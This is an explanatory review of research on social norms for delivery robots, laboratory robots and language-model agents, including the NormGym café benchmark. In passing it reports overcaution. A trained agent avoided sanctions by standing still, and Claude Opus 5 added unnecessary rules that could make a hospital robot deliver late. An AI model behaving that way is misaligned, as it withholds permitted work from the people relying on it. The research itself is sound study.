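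Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, studied Starship's commercial delivery service. They collected about 12 hours of video over three days in the English towns of Milton Keynes and Northampton, partly by ordering goods and following the robots that brought them. Pelikan also spent a week observing in Tallinn, Estonia. The team analyzed short clips moment by moment instead of counting who yielded. This method reveals adjustments too small to record on an observation form.

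Pelikan and colleagues conclude that people on the street in effect grant delivery robots passage, and they call the adjustments people make "accommodation work". In one clip, two people walking side by side fall into single file and squeeze past a lamppost to let a robot through. In another, a worker outside a restaurant pulls his trolley back twice and waits to place a traffic cone until the robot has gone, all in about ten seconds. They also saw a robot brake so hard, for no visible reason, that a person walking behind nearly tripped over it.

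In one clip, a window cleaner stops work to make room for the robot, which slows down where a person would have hurried through. The cleaner says "hurry up" and gives it a little kick. Unlike the kicks that hospital staff gave their robot, this one follows a favour and comes with a reproach, which suggests that the cleaner expected anyone who is let through to go promptly. Pelikan and colleagues write that accommodation doesn't imply acceptance, and that it suggests the other side should do something in return.

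People also help the robots with tasks the robots can't do. Pelikan and colleagues filmed a passer-by pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing for one. *Walking with Robots* (2026) contrasts the common portrayal of these machines as fully autonomous with an earlier study in Tallinn, where passers-by freed robots stuck in snow. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) notes the ethical objection that such helpers work for a delivery company for free. Nobody is obliged to give the company this help, and it would be a mistake to build a service that depends on it.

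Nobody has measured what share of the coordination people do. Twelve hours of video from two towns can't yield a percentage, and Marohn, whose West Hollywood study has only 25 observations, calls for a larger one. But the studies agree that people do a good deal of it, which requires them to notice the robot. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* reports that where foot traffic moved fast, very few pedestrians looked down, and the knee-high robot often nearly collided or swerved at the last moment. Because people's perception can fail too, a robot that relies on them to yield has to be visible to them.

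### Complaints, petitions and bans

Most delivery robots don't respond to a frown that would make a person apologize. Zhou suggests giving robots a way to register people's displeasure, such as a red patch with a footprint on it that people could use to push the robot aside. Until something like this exists, people have to complain to the company, which is difficult if nobody knows which company it is. When robots appeared in Glendale, the council didn't at first know who was supplying them.

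Formal complaints are rare in at least one city. Santa Monica has 50 to 100 Coco robots, and Trevor Thomas, who manages the city's programme, told Next City that somebody complains of brusque treatment only "every once in a while". Complaints are a poor measure of what people think, though the robots may in fact behave well, and they at least try to avoid people, unlike the one in Amsterdam. People shouted or gestured at the Amsterdam robot in only two of 427 conflicts, yet in 11 of the 32 interviews that followed encounters, somebody said it should change its behaviour. Most interviewees were otherwise positive, and the interviewers had asked directly whether the robot should adapt, which invites suggestions. Even so, most of the people who wanted a change would probably never have contacted a city office.

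Josh Robertson started a petition to pause Chicago's trial of delivery robots after he and others had stepped aside for one. "We instinctively got out of its way", he says in CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*, and he objects that this happened in a space for pedestrians. People may often yield to robots, then, without endorsing a norm that they should. The petition had about 800 signatures in the autumn of 2025 and about 4,400 by June 2026.

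Daniel La Spata, who represents the 1st Ward on Chicago's city council, asked residents whether the robots should be allowed into more of the ward. In nearly 84% of the more than 750 replies, residents strongly opposed sharing the sidewalks with them, according to CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority*. Many people care enough to demand a change, but these figures don't show what the average Chicagoan thinks, because petitions and open surveys mostly attract people with strong feelings. Carlotta Trevino, a resident who likes the robots, said that "they stop for you, they move out of the way".

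Two robots, one from Serve and one from Coco, also smashed glass bus shelters in Chicago within a week of each other in March 2026. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* quotes Coco as saying this was its first collision with such a structure in more than a million miles. Many sensors have trouble detecting glass, which could well explain the crashes, but both companies were still investigating.

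La Spata refused the expansion, and Futurism's *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry* reports that he had earlier kept Serve out of the ward for a time. Coco agreed to stay within its existing area. By June, according to MyJoyOnline, Chicago had banned the robots from two small areas. The service is still growing elsewhere in the city. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* reports that in early December Serve extended it to parts of the South Side with more than 48,000 residents. The whole trial will end in May 2027 unless the city council acts, which gives the companies a reason to win people over.

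Toronto has kept robots off its sidewalks since 2021, and San Francisco limits them to less busy areas. In Sheffield, people have reportedly vandalised robots that Starship supplies to Uber Eats. Starship's Danny Pass replied that the robots are "friendly" and "polite", and that people need time to get used to them. The vandals may have objected to how the robots behave or to their effect on jobs, or they may have had no particular grievance, so it is hard to infer from the vandalism which norm the robots broke, if any.

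In the spring of 2026, Glendale's council voted 3–2 to bring back a moratorium. Butcher's *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program* reports that by the summer the council had decided against an immediate one, after Serve told it that 20,000 deliveries since January 2025 had replaced as many car trips. That may overstate the benefit, since some customers would have walked or gone without. The council has since approved a one-year trial in which two companies may run 30 robots each. Butcher's *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras* reports that the city will be able to cancel the agreements at 30 days' notice for its own "convenience". The city would not have to prove that a robot had broken a rule, which is useful when hardly any rules exist, but the companies could lose their agreements simply because the council changed its mind.

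### People who cannot step aside

Most people can step around a delivery robot in a second or two. Someone in a wheelchair may be unable to get down the kerb and have to reverse to the last driveway. If the wheelchair user can't move aside and the robot waits too, only the robot can end the stand-off. A robot that has learned from its encounters that people nearly always make way will wrongly expect the same of people who can't.

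Overall success rates can hide how often delivery robots block people who cannot step off the sidewalk. In CBS News' *Glendale sees robot delivery fleet boom*, Serve says that more than 99% of its deliveries go without a hitch. Suppose that a robot meets 20 people on each of 20,000 deliveries, and that one person in 200 cannot step off the sidewalk. Robots would then meet such people 2,000 times. If they blocked the way in a tenth of those meetings, 200 people would be stuck. Even if the company counted each case as a hitch, 99% of deliveries would still go smoothly, and it might not count them, since the food would still arrive. A better test would stage meetings between robots and wheelchair users on narrow sidewalks and record who has to move, and how far.

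David Rodriguez, a co-founder of the operator Robot.com, proposes a stricter rule. He told Next City that robots should stay off any sidewalk too narrow for one to pass a wheelchair. He declined to name a width, but ISO's shy distance can be used to calculate one. The table assumes a shy distance of 0.6 metres, a robot and a pedestrian each 0.6 metres wide, and a wheelchair 0.75 metres wide. It leaves out any clearance from walls or the kerb.

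| Who passes the robot | Gap required | Width of sidewalk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Another robot | 0.3 m | 1.5 m |
| A pedestrian | 0.6 m | 1.8 m |
| A wheelchair user | 0.6 m | 1.95 m |

On these figures, two robots could pass each other on Amsterdam's narrow sidewalks, but a robot could not properly pass a person. Rodriguez's rule would keep robots off these sidewalks and off many older streets in many cities. A milder version would let a robot use a narrow stretch only if it could see that the stretch was empty and could back out when somebody entered. That requires good perception and a robot that gives the person's trip priority over its own, so the strict rule is safer where many people use wheelchairs.

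West Hollywood's new contract with delivery robot operators penalizes them for violating disability access rules or leaving their permitted area. Its first agreement with them, in 2020, contained no penalties. The city also takes $4 per robot per day from the operators' advertising revenue. It puts the fines and fees into a fund for accessible sidewalks, which is expected to raise between $40,000 and $80,000 a year, according to a city report.

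The operators point out that wheelchair users and robots need much the same infrastructure. Coco found that missing kerb ramps had cut off certain blocks in Venice, Los Angeles, and the city installed three ramps at its request. Robot.com recorded about 35,000 data points on sidewalk conditions in a year, including dips and bumps that could stop a wheelchair. Apart from the ramps in Venice, cities do not yet seem to have used such data for repairs. Even where there is a ramp, a robot parked at the top can leave a wheelchair user stuck in the road.

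## Robots among people in the laboratory

People step aside for delivery robots, but on a sidewalk it is hard to tell which feature of the robot makes them do it. In a laboratory, researchers can stage the same encounter many times and change one thing, such as the robot's speed or the side of the corridor it uses. To choose what to change, they need an idea of what a robot must get right around people. Research on how people think about norms offers one, and research on how robots move offers another.

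### What a robot must store and learn

Malle and colleagues define norms by how many people follow them and how strongly people demand compliance. They say a robot would need to store each norm together with its context to use norms as people do. A robot that knows "speak quietly" must also know that this applies on a ward at night but not in the loading bay.

The robot could first work out its context from clues such as the room, the hour and who is present in what role, and then activate all the norms for that type of situation. Or it could let single features trigger single norms, so that a sleeping patient triggers "speak quietly" anywhere. With the first method, a robot that misjudges the context applies a whole set of wrong norms. With the second, it goes wrong only on the features it misreads, but it may miss norms that depend on how features are related, such as who is speaking to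 whom.

Prescriptions give the robot goals, while prohibitions rule out certain ways of pursuing them. Checking every plan against every norm could take far too much computing, so Malle and colleagues suggest that the robot first compare a new goal with the shorter list of prescriptions for its context. If the goal isn't on the list, the robot can query it, for instance by saying that the goal is not among its duties. Each norm also needs a strength, so that when two norms conflict, the robot breaks the one people demand less strongly. Kasenberg and Scheutz's simulated vacuum cleaner uses weights in a similar way.

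People learn norms from four kinds of evidence, and Malle and colleagues want robots to use them all because each has gaps.

| Evidence | Example | What a robot could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A sign asks for silence | Most norms, because people seldom state them |
| What people do | Everyone at the beach queues for ice cream | Prohibitions, because people who obey them do nothing visible, and the difference between norms and desires, because everyone eats ice cream too |
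| Costs and benefits | Queuing delays the person who does it and helps others | Anything that requires knowing what people wanted and gave up |
| Approval and disapproval | Someone scolds a queue-jumper | Prescriptions, because nobody praises people for queuing, and prohibitions that people rarely break |

Malle and colleagues would give a robot a starting set of norms and let it revise them as people instruct it, correct it and answer its questions, because they don't want it to learn what angers people by trial and error on a ward. Some people will teach the robot badly or mislead it on purpose, and they mostly trust the rest of the community to make up for that.

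Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, tested how much norms depend on context. They showed 80 people pictures of scenes such as a library, a beach and a boardroom. For each picture, people had a minute to type either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. The researchers took the ten most common prescriptions and the ten most common prohibitions for each of eight scenes. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared in only one scene each, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions.

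In a second experiment, 100 people judged whether norms applied to a scene. Nearly all of them recognised the prescriptions the first group had produced for that scene, and they rejected prescriptions from other scenes about half the time. They were slower with prohibitions and worse at telling which scene they came from. A hospital could therefore probably reuse some of a robot's prohibitions from room to room, but would have to write most of its prescriptions separately for each type of room. The hospital would also have to ask people about robots specifically, since they may not expect the same of a robot in a library as of a reader.

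### Principles for moving among people

Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, drew on discussions among roboticists at a symposium in 2022. They define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its own goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the people and robots around it are no worse off, or are even better off. They break this down into eight principles:

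- **Safety:** the robot does not harm people, other robots or its surroundings.
- **Comfort:** it does not annoy or stress people, for example by moving jerkily or coming too close.
- **Legibility:** others can tell what it is about to do. It might call out "corner" before a blind corner, as restaurant staff do.
- **Politeness:** it is considerate in how it moves and speaks, and says "excuse me" when it has to squeeze past.
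- **Social competency:** it follows local norms and conventions, such as which side to pass on.
- **Understanding other agents:** it predicts what others will do, and notices, for instance, that two people are in conversation before it drives between them.
- **Proactivity:** it takes the initiative to prevent a deadlock, such as by inviting someone to enter an elevator first.
- **Contextual appropriateness:** it gives the other seven principles the weight that the situation calls for. A robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor can be less polite.

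The two lists overlap a good deal. Both require a robot to recognise its context, follow local norms, and work out what people are trying to do, though Malle and colleagues want this last ability mainly so that the robot can learn. Under both, conflicts are settled by weighing one consideration against another.

Francis and colleagues list compliance with norms as one of eight principles, but most of the other seven would also count as norms for Malle and colleagues, because people demand that others not collide with them, cut in or push past without a word. Legibility is the most likely exception. Drivers have to signal, but pedestrians seldom demand signals from each other, because they can usually tell where someone is going from their gaze and walk. A robot without a face has to show where it is going in some other way.

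### Passing in corridors and doorways

When two people meet in a narrow corridor, they turn their bodies and slide past each other. In *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?*, Senft, Satake and Kanda (2022) programmed a robot to do both to varying degrees and tested it with 23 people. Ikeda, Higger and colleagues report in *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles* that people preferred the robot that moved as humans do.

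In their own experiment, Ikeda and colleagues compared social norms, perceived safety and legibility. They filmed Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, as it came around a blind corner into a corridor 1.5 metres wide and met a person coming the other way. In one video the robot kept to the right, walked at 0.5 metres per second and pointed its arm where it was going. The other three videos each changed one of these behaviours, so that the robot walked down the middle, sped up to 1.3 metres per second, or did not point. The researchers recruited 200 people online, excluded 34 who failed an attention check, and had the other 166 rate and rank the videos.

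People ranked the robot that did everything right first and the one in the middle of the corridor last, with the fast robot and the one that didn't point about equal. They even rated the robot in the middle as less safe than the fast one, so Ikeda and colleagues advise engineers to treat norms as particularly important.

Two features of the experiment favoured that conclusion. Participants first watched a video of people keeping to the right, which would have reminded them of the convention. A robot in the middle of a narrow corridor also leaves people little room. In a corridor 1.5 metres wide, a robot half a metre wide would leave half a metre on each side, but it could leave nearly a metre if it kept close to the wall. Viewers may have thought it unsafe because the person had so little space, whatever they felt about the convention. In a corridor three metres wide, the same robot would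 leave 1.25 metres on each side, and a low safety rating there would be much better evidence that the breach itself worries people.

Changing one feature also lowered the ratings for the other two. The robot that didn't point, for example, got lower marks for following norms. Ikeda and colleagues take this as evidence that the principles depend on each other, but people who dislike a robot for one reason may mark it down on everything.

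Keeping right does not settle who goes first through a doorway that fits only one at a time. In *After You* (2018), Thomas and Vaughan presented a way for a robot to negotiate doorways with people and other robots. They then used feedback from a user study to make the robot more communicative and assertive, so that people would recognise when it had the right of way. They compared the two versions in a second user study, reported in *Right of Way, Assertiveness and Social Recognition in Human-Robot Doorway Interaction* (2019).

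As on the sidewalk, people who let an assertive robot pass may only want to avoid a collision. To find out whether they think it is the robot's turn, researchers could have a second person push in ahead of the robot and see whether anyone objects. People who recognise a right of way should mind when somebody ignores it.

A robot that yields also has to show that it is yielding. If it just stops, the person can't tell whether it is giving way, has broken down or is about to move again. This may be how the stand-off in Glendale arose. *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction* (2021) addresses this with cues a robot can use at a doorway to show that it is letting someone go first.

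### A robot that cheats

In *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, Lawrence (2023) wanted people to experience a breach of a norm themselves, rather than judge a video of how a robot treats somebody else. At the University of Waterloo in Canada, 60 people, averaging about 24 years old, each played a scavenger hunt against Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. They believed every object they found was worth $2 and that the robot was acting on its own, although hidden operators were directing it.

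The robot played fair with half the participants and broke a norm on each of its last four turns with the others. It rammed two boxes marked "Fragile", ran over into the participant's turn, made a loud noise when everyone was supposed to keep quiet, and stole a cup from the participant's bin. Afterwards the participants filled in questionnaires. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the breaches had no effect.

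| Average score (possible range) | Fair robot | Cheating robot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort (6–30) | 11.55 | 14.80 | 0.0025 |
| Trust (5–25) | 14.65 | 12.57 | 0.046 |
| Enjoyment (9–45) | 37.58 | 35.03 | 0.042 |
| Competence (5–25) | 18.94 | 17.87 | 0.183 |
| Warmth (5–25) | 13.23 | 13.30 | 0.933 |

The rise in discomfort is the most reliable of these results. Lawrence compared six questionnaire scores, and a cautious correction for six tests requires a p-value below about 0.008, which the results for trust and enjoyment don't meet.

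The cheating robot also tended to win, while the fair robot usually lost, and the theft seemed to cost the participant $2. Part of the drop in enjoyment may therefore have been disappointment at losing. A fair robot good enough to win would have been a better comparison. Participants showed more anger and surprise with the cheating robot but also more amusement, and some found the theft funny.

Lawrence also measured sweating and heartbeat with sensors on the hand, but technical problems left usable data from only 25 people. Skin conductance, which rises when people are agitated, peaked more often during all four breaches than while the same people were reading quietly. The fair robot produced no such increase. Heart-rate variability changed in the expected direction, but the change was not statistically significant. A loud noise or a collision would startle anyone, whether or not it broke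 a norm, so the increases during the overrun and the theft, which were quiet, are more informative.

The robot announced what it was doing, with remarks such as "I just need a little longer", so that people would think it was breaking the norms on purpose. That may be why its competence rating hardly fell. A study with only 30 people in each group would fail about three times in four to detect a real drop of the size Lawrence measured, so the result is weak evidence that there was no real drop.

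Outside the laboratory, someone who sees a robot hit a box often can't tell whether it failed to detect the box or decided to push through. Lawrence could test how much this matters by having the robot ram the boxes and then say either that it hadn't seen them or that it needed to get past. According to Lawrence's review, Frazier and colleagues did something similar on video, comparing a robot that followed norms with one that violated them and one that made mistakes, and found that people trusted the norm-following robot more.

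### Giving a reason for refusing

People also break norms, sometimes by telling robots to do something wrong. A robot may then have more than one reason to refuse. If someone asks it to fetch a colleague's backpack so that he can get into her laptop, the robot could say that this would be wrong or that the backpack is too heavy for it to carry, and both might be true.

Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, asked 97 Americans online which reasons they wanted to hear when a robot refused a command. In their videos, a small humanoid robot called Nao stands between two people, one of them asleep. The other orders it to push, drop or throw a cup onto the sleeper. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Pushing was the easiest action for the robot, and throwing was nearly impossible. Each participant saw three of the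 nine possible commands and chose among four refusals each time. Together, the participants made 291 choices.

| Reason the robot gave | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| The act would be wrong | 132 |
| The act would be wrong, and the robot might fail at it | 126 |
| The robot might fail at it | 13 |
| None | 20 |

People chose a refusal that mentioned the norm 89% of the time, regardless of how harmful or difficult the act was. This makes sense, because a robot that says only that its arm is too weak to throw the coffee implies that it would throw it if it could.

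The even split over whether to mention ability as well is harder to interpret. Hanson and colleagues had told participants beforehand what the robot could do, so mentioning it gave them no new information. It would be more useful to a patient who doesn't know that a robot can't carry hot drinks safely. The commands were also all fairly bad. Participants rated even the command involving the empty cup 4.7 out of 7 for wrongness on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about minor matters, such as an order to drive between two people who are talking.

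### Polite refusals and hints

A refusal can also be too polite to work. Mott and colleagues had found signs of this in an earlier laboratory experiment, but it included only 31 students, all from one engineering university. In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment online with 200 people. In the story, two people called Sam and Riley are building circuits with a robot that keeps their score and hands out their payment codes. While Sam is out of the room, Riley asks the robot to tamper with a payment code, help with cheating, join in bullying Sam or play a prank on him. The robot refuses in one of four styles, and viewers rate the refusal from 1 to 7.

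| Style of refusal | Likely to be effective | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and blunt | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Direct and formal, with apologies or deference to rules | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Indirect and chummy | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Indirect, by hints | 4.05 | 5.14 |

Viewers thought the direct refusals were more effective and appropriate than indirect ones, and the formal style the most appropriate. This agrees with the earlier results. One participant complained about a hint, "How is the team member supposed to know whether that's a yes or no?" Viewers also rated the formal refusal the most polite of the four, so politeness itself was not the problem.

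Mott and colleagues also expected people to prefer a harsher style for worse requests, but the ratings did not show this preference. They suggest that their four requests may have been too similar in severity to reveal it.

The effectiveness scores are only predictions, because viewers guessed how Riley, an actor, would react. Researchers could test these predictions by giving participants a real reason to cheat and counting how many ask again after each type of refusal.

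Many participants wanted to know more before they judged the robot. Some asked whether Riley had made such requests before, and others asked whether the robot would report him. The same refusal would be a mild rebuke if the robot told no one, but Riley could lose his job if it told his supervisor.

### Questions that suggest consent

A robot that asks a clarifying question about an unacceptable command can seem willing to carry it out, even if it later refuses. For example, someone might tell a robot to destroy "the computer" when there are two in front of it. Many dialogue systems for robots ask for clarification as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before checking whether the command is acceptable, so the robot asks which computer to destroy. Jackson (2022), in *Agency and Influence*, argues that this suggests the robot is willing to destroy one of them, because people normally ask only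 for information they need. If the person then chooses the computer on the left and the robot refuses, it still hasn't ruled out destroying the one on the right.

Jackson tested this twice. In the first experiment, 60 people read about a robot in front of two important laboratory computers. They rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one, and how permissible the robot would think it. Half of them then read an exchange in which the robot, told to destroy the computer, asked "the one on the left or the one on the right?" The other half read the same exchange, but with a command to inspect the computer. Everyone then answered the same questions again. In the second experiment, 58 people watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, and "knock over" replaced "destroy".

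In both experiments, the harmful exchange made people more inclined to think the robot saw nothing wrong with the damage, and more tolerant of the damage themselves. In the video experiment, each effect was large, at about one standard deviation, and the data were more than 300 times as likely if the exchange had an effect as if it had none.

The evidence about the robot's apparent willingness is convincing, but the change in people's own opinions may have another cause. In the comparison group, nobody told the robot to break anything, so some participants may have changed their minds because of the order rather than the robot's question. A person who calmly orders a robot to knock over a computer might have a good reason, for example that the computer is scrap. A third group that saw the robot refuse the same order immediately would show how much the question contributed. Jackson claims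 only that the norm weakened in that situation. Participants answered right after the exchange, so the effect may have been brief.

A robot could avoid the problem by checking every interpretation of a command before it asks anything. It would refuse if none were acceptable, and otherwise ask only about the acceptable ones. Jackson also developed and evaluated an algorithm to fix the problem.

None of this is a reason for robots to ask for confirmation less often. The Waymo in Austin asked whether it was looking at a school bus with active signals, a factual question that doesn't suggest the car is willing to pass a loading bus. Malle and colleagues' robot says that a goal is not among its duties, which makes its doubt clear before anyone can think it has consented.

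### Which requirements researchers have tested

Experiments support some of the requirements on the two lists much better than others.

| Requirement | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Norms that depend on context | People name and recognise different norms for different scenes | Tests of how people react to a robot that switches norms between rooms |
| Norms of different strengths | People largely agree on how to order phrases from "suggested" to "required" | Tests of a robot that uses these strengths among people |
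| Following conventions | Ikeda and colleagues' corridor videos | Wider corridors and live encounters |
| Legibility | The pointing arm in the same videos | Whether people get out of the way sooner |
| Comfort | Lawrence's scavenger hunt | A fair robot that wins |
| Politeness | Mott and colleagues' refusals | Whether people stop asking |
| Proactivity | Thomas and Vaughan's assertive doorway robot | Whether people think the robot is entitled to go first |
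| Learning from several sources, and revising norms | Proposals for physical robots | Tests over weeks or months |

Jackson combined software that recognises places with a planner that takes norms into account, and tested the combination on a wheeled robot. This shows that engineers can build such a system, but not yet that people get on better with it.

Most of these experiments also relied on what people said about a robot they had only just seen. People ranking robots may care about things that hardly affect what they do in a corridor. A ranking study of the Amsterdam robot, for example, would have shown that some people wanted it to change its behaviour, but not how readily they stepped aside.

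Opinions may also change with familiarity. A nurse who meets the same robot 30 times a day could stop noticing that it points, or come to hate hearing it say "excuse me".

Long trials matter most for learning, since a robot can't revise its norms in a single encounter. Malle, Rosen and colleagues propose working up to this in stages. People would first name the norms for each setting. A program would then suggest actions for a given scene while people corrected it, first in a simple game and later in virtual reality. The researchers would use a physical robot only after that. Their experiments with people cover the first stage. The later stages have been tested mostly on software agents, which can break a norm thousands of times without hurting anyone.

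## Software agents learning an unknown norm from sanctions

A new care home worker has to learn how the residents queue for snacks and who may change the television channel. These norms are unwritten, so she watches the others and notices who gets told off. This takes normative competence, the ability to find out which norms a community enforces and adjust one's conduct to them. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether software agents have this ability by putting a newcomer into a simulated café with one hidden norm. The paper defines a norm much as Hadfield and Weingast would, as a public classification of conduct backed by sanctions.

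### One episode in the café

The café is a grid with a counter, chairs and three exits. Six to ten agents in orange, green or blue shirts move around it, each moving one square or waiting at each step. The newcomer has to reach a particular place, such as a seat, and then leave. If any agent breaks the norm, a red X visible to everyone marks that agent for one step. Agents can physically make forbidden moves, so the newcomer can't learn the norm by finding out which moves are blocked.

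Li and colleagues wrote 50 norms in four families.

| Family | Norms | Example | What the newcomer must keep track of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the bottom door | Which squares agents enter |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two turns in a row | The timing and order of an agent's own moves |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue runs two steps to the left of the counter, then straight back | Where the others are standing |
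| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom and blue by the right | Who belongs to which group, or how many are already there |

Suppose the hidden norm is that nobody may leave by the bottom door. The newcomer carries out tasks in the café for 200 steps. At every step it chooses a move and writes down its best guess at the norm, with a confidence score. One of the other agents doesn't know the norm either and always takes the shortest way out, so the newcomer will probably see an X at the bottom door eventually. It may also get an X itself and lose 20 points, as much as it earns for a whole task.

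In the test that follows, the newcomer acts on its last guess and can no longer revise it. It plays three new episodes in the café and three in a place it hasn't seen before, such as a clothing shop or a hospital. In each one, the shortest route breaks the norm. In this example, the newcomer has to take a seat close to the bottom door, so if it hasn't understood the norm, it will leave through that door.

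The main score is joint success, which counts an episode only if the newcomer reaches both its goals and never breaks the norm. An agent that stands still for the whole episode scores nothing, even though it never breaks the norm. An agent that takes the shortest route also scores nothing.

### Finding out the norm and following it

The newcomers were large language models, the type of program behind chatbots. They received a picture of the room and a written description. The table gives the percentage of café episodes that ended in joint success.

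| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| Best human result | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, knowing the norm | 100 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |

The tasks were easy, and Claude Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals, but in many episodes it broke the norm on the way. Its joint success fell only to 51.3% in unfamiliar places, so what it had learned in the café mostly carried over.

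As the last row shows, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 14 of the 150 café episodes when Li and colleagues told it the norm, and in 84 when it had to discover the norm itself. About five-sixths of those 84 failures therefore came from not knowing the norm, and the rest from trouble carrying it out.

The human score of 88% is less comparable with the models' scores than it looks, because it is based on the best result for each norm, while the models' scores are averages. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people tried each norm. The human result shows that the tests are solvable, but an average person might score well below 88%.

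Li and colleagues also trained simpler programs from scratch, for a million steps on each norm. Without penalties, one of them reached every goal in the café but kept to the norm in only 6.7% of episodes. With penalties for violations and collisions, it reached only 10.7% of its goals, and joint success rose only to 8.0%. It spent more than half its steps waiting, and in nearly a fifth of episodes it did nothing else. It had learned to avoid sanctions by staying still, much like the driverless cars that stop too readily.

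### Learning from one's own mistakes

The stronger language models' guesses about the norm improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then largely stopped improving, although the models kept breaking the norm and getting sanctioned for it. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after seeing others comply.

In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol had decided that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, the other agents made 173 such moves, none of which got an X. The model kept its guess until it received a sanction that the guess couldn't explain.

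In NormGym every violation gets an X, so a single unpunished move in the café should have been enough for GPT-5.6 Sol to reject its guess. Even if onlookers had caught only one violation in 20, the chance of 173 in a row going unpunished would have been about one in 7,000. Silence is much weaker evidence on a real sidewalk. Pedestrians in Amsterdam protested at the robot there in only two of 427 conflicts. If people objected to violations at that rate, 173 in a row would pass without a protest 44% of the time, so a delivery robot would be right not to take their silence for permission.

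The way the test presents sanctions may explain part of the models' preference for their own mistakes. The picture shows everybody's X, but only the newcomer's is also described in words. Language models tend to handle norms better in text than in pictures. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five older models on 30 short stories about norms such as queuing and knocking on doors, and then on the same stories as comic strips. The models answered questions about the norms and sanctions more accurately from the text. Describing everyone's sanctions in the same words would test how much this matters in NormGym.

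Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others, or about equally on others' experience and their own. For a physical robot, learning from others is far better than the trial and error that Malle and colleagues wanted to avoid on the ward.

Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The model did best when it had practised both choosing permitted moves and judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. On new norms, this raised joint success in the café from zero to 13.7%, or seven of 51 episodes. The next best method succeeded in two episodes, so the ranking of the methods could easily be due to chance.

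The model learned the exercises, and its judgements of other agents' moves improved from 53.4% correct, hardly better than chance, to 83.6%. But in the café, its guesses still barely changed when it watched others. It could apply a norm to another agent's move when asked, but rarely did so while pursuing its own task. The experiment covers only one small model, and a larger one might gain more.

### Copying too much

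A newcomer can also make the opposite mistake of treating everything others do as a norm. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which Hadfield also worked on, sets its test in a debate instead of a café. A small language model has to answer difficult multiple-choice questions and does better if it can see how two other agents reasoned. They share their reasoning only if the model's message follows a hidden norm, such as including a smiley or writing the made-up word "plok" for "therefore". Otherwise they send back "No response", which shows that something is wrong but not what.

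Newcomers that had only a memory of past debates mostly failed to learn the norms. Wynn and colleagues then added a second program that studied the earlier messages and edited the newcomer's own to fit. This helped, but the results varied by norm. On average, the edited messages followed norms that required inserting a symbol or fixed phrase 61% of the time, but followed norms that required using a word an exact number of times only 17% of the time.

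In the next test, the other agents also had individual habits unrelated to the norm. The newcomer copied these too, and versions that followed the norm more reliably tended to copy more of the habits. In one debate, the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The program's description of the norm correctly listed the lightning bolt, but it also listed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" as requirements.

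Copying everything can be sensible for a newcomer who is unsure which rules are real. NormGym's scoring penalizes one violation as much as 200 steps, so if a supposed rule has even a 5% chance of being real, it's worth taking up to ten extra steps to obey it. Somebody in her first week at the care home might well copy the others and work out later which parts matter.

The defence fails when copying has a downside. Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer to 200 words, told both it and the editing program about the limit, and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. A selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm, but most versions got worse at both the norm and the questions. With the strongest editing model, both scores fell by over 50%. Preschool children were more selective in experiments that Wynn and colleagues cite, copying fewer pointless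 actions when copying had a downside.

In the café, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was harder to distract. Li and colleagues took eight norms it had already mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of them. On one of the other two, where the real norm was to avoid the bottom door, it interpreted the pauses as evidence of queuing and right of way. A red X is also a much clearer signal than silence, so the sanctions may explain the better result as much as the model does.

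Even good guesses contained unnecessary rules. In Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% of the rules were neither stated nor implied by the norm. In one case, it described the shape of a queue correctly but added areas to avoid and a route to the exit. A hospital robot that added rules like these might offend nobody but deliver linen late because it avoided corridors it was allowed to use.

### Silly rules

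Both tests use norms with arbitrary content so that a model can't succeed by reproducing a norm from its training data. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield call such norms "silly rules", meaning rules that have no direct effect on anyone's welfare but that people still enforce, as they do with dress codes and greeting rituals.

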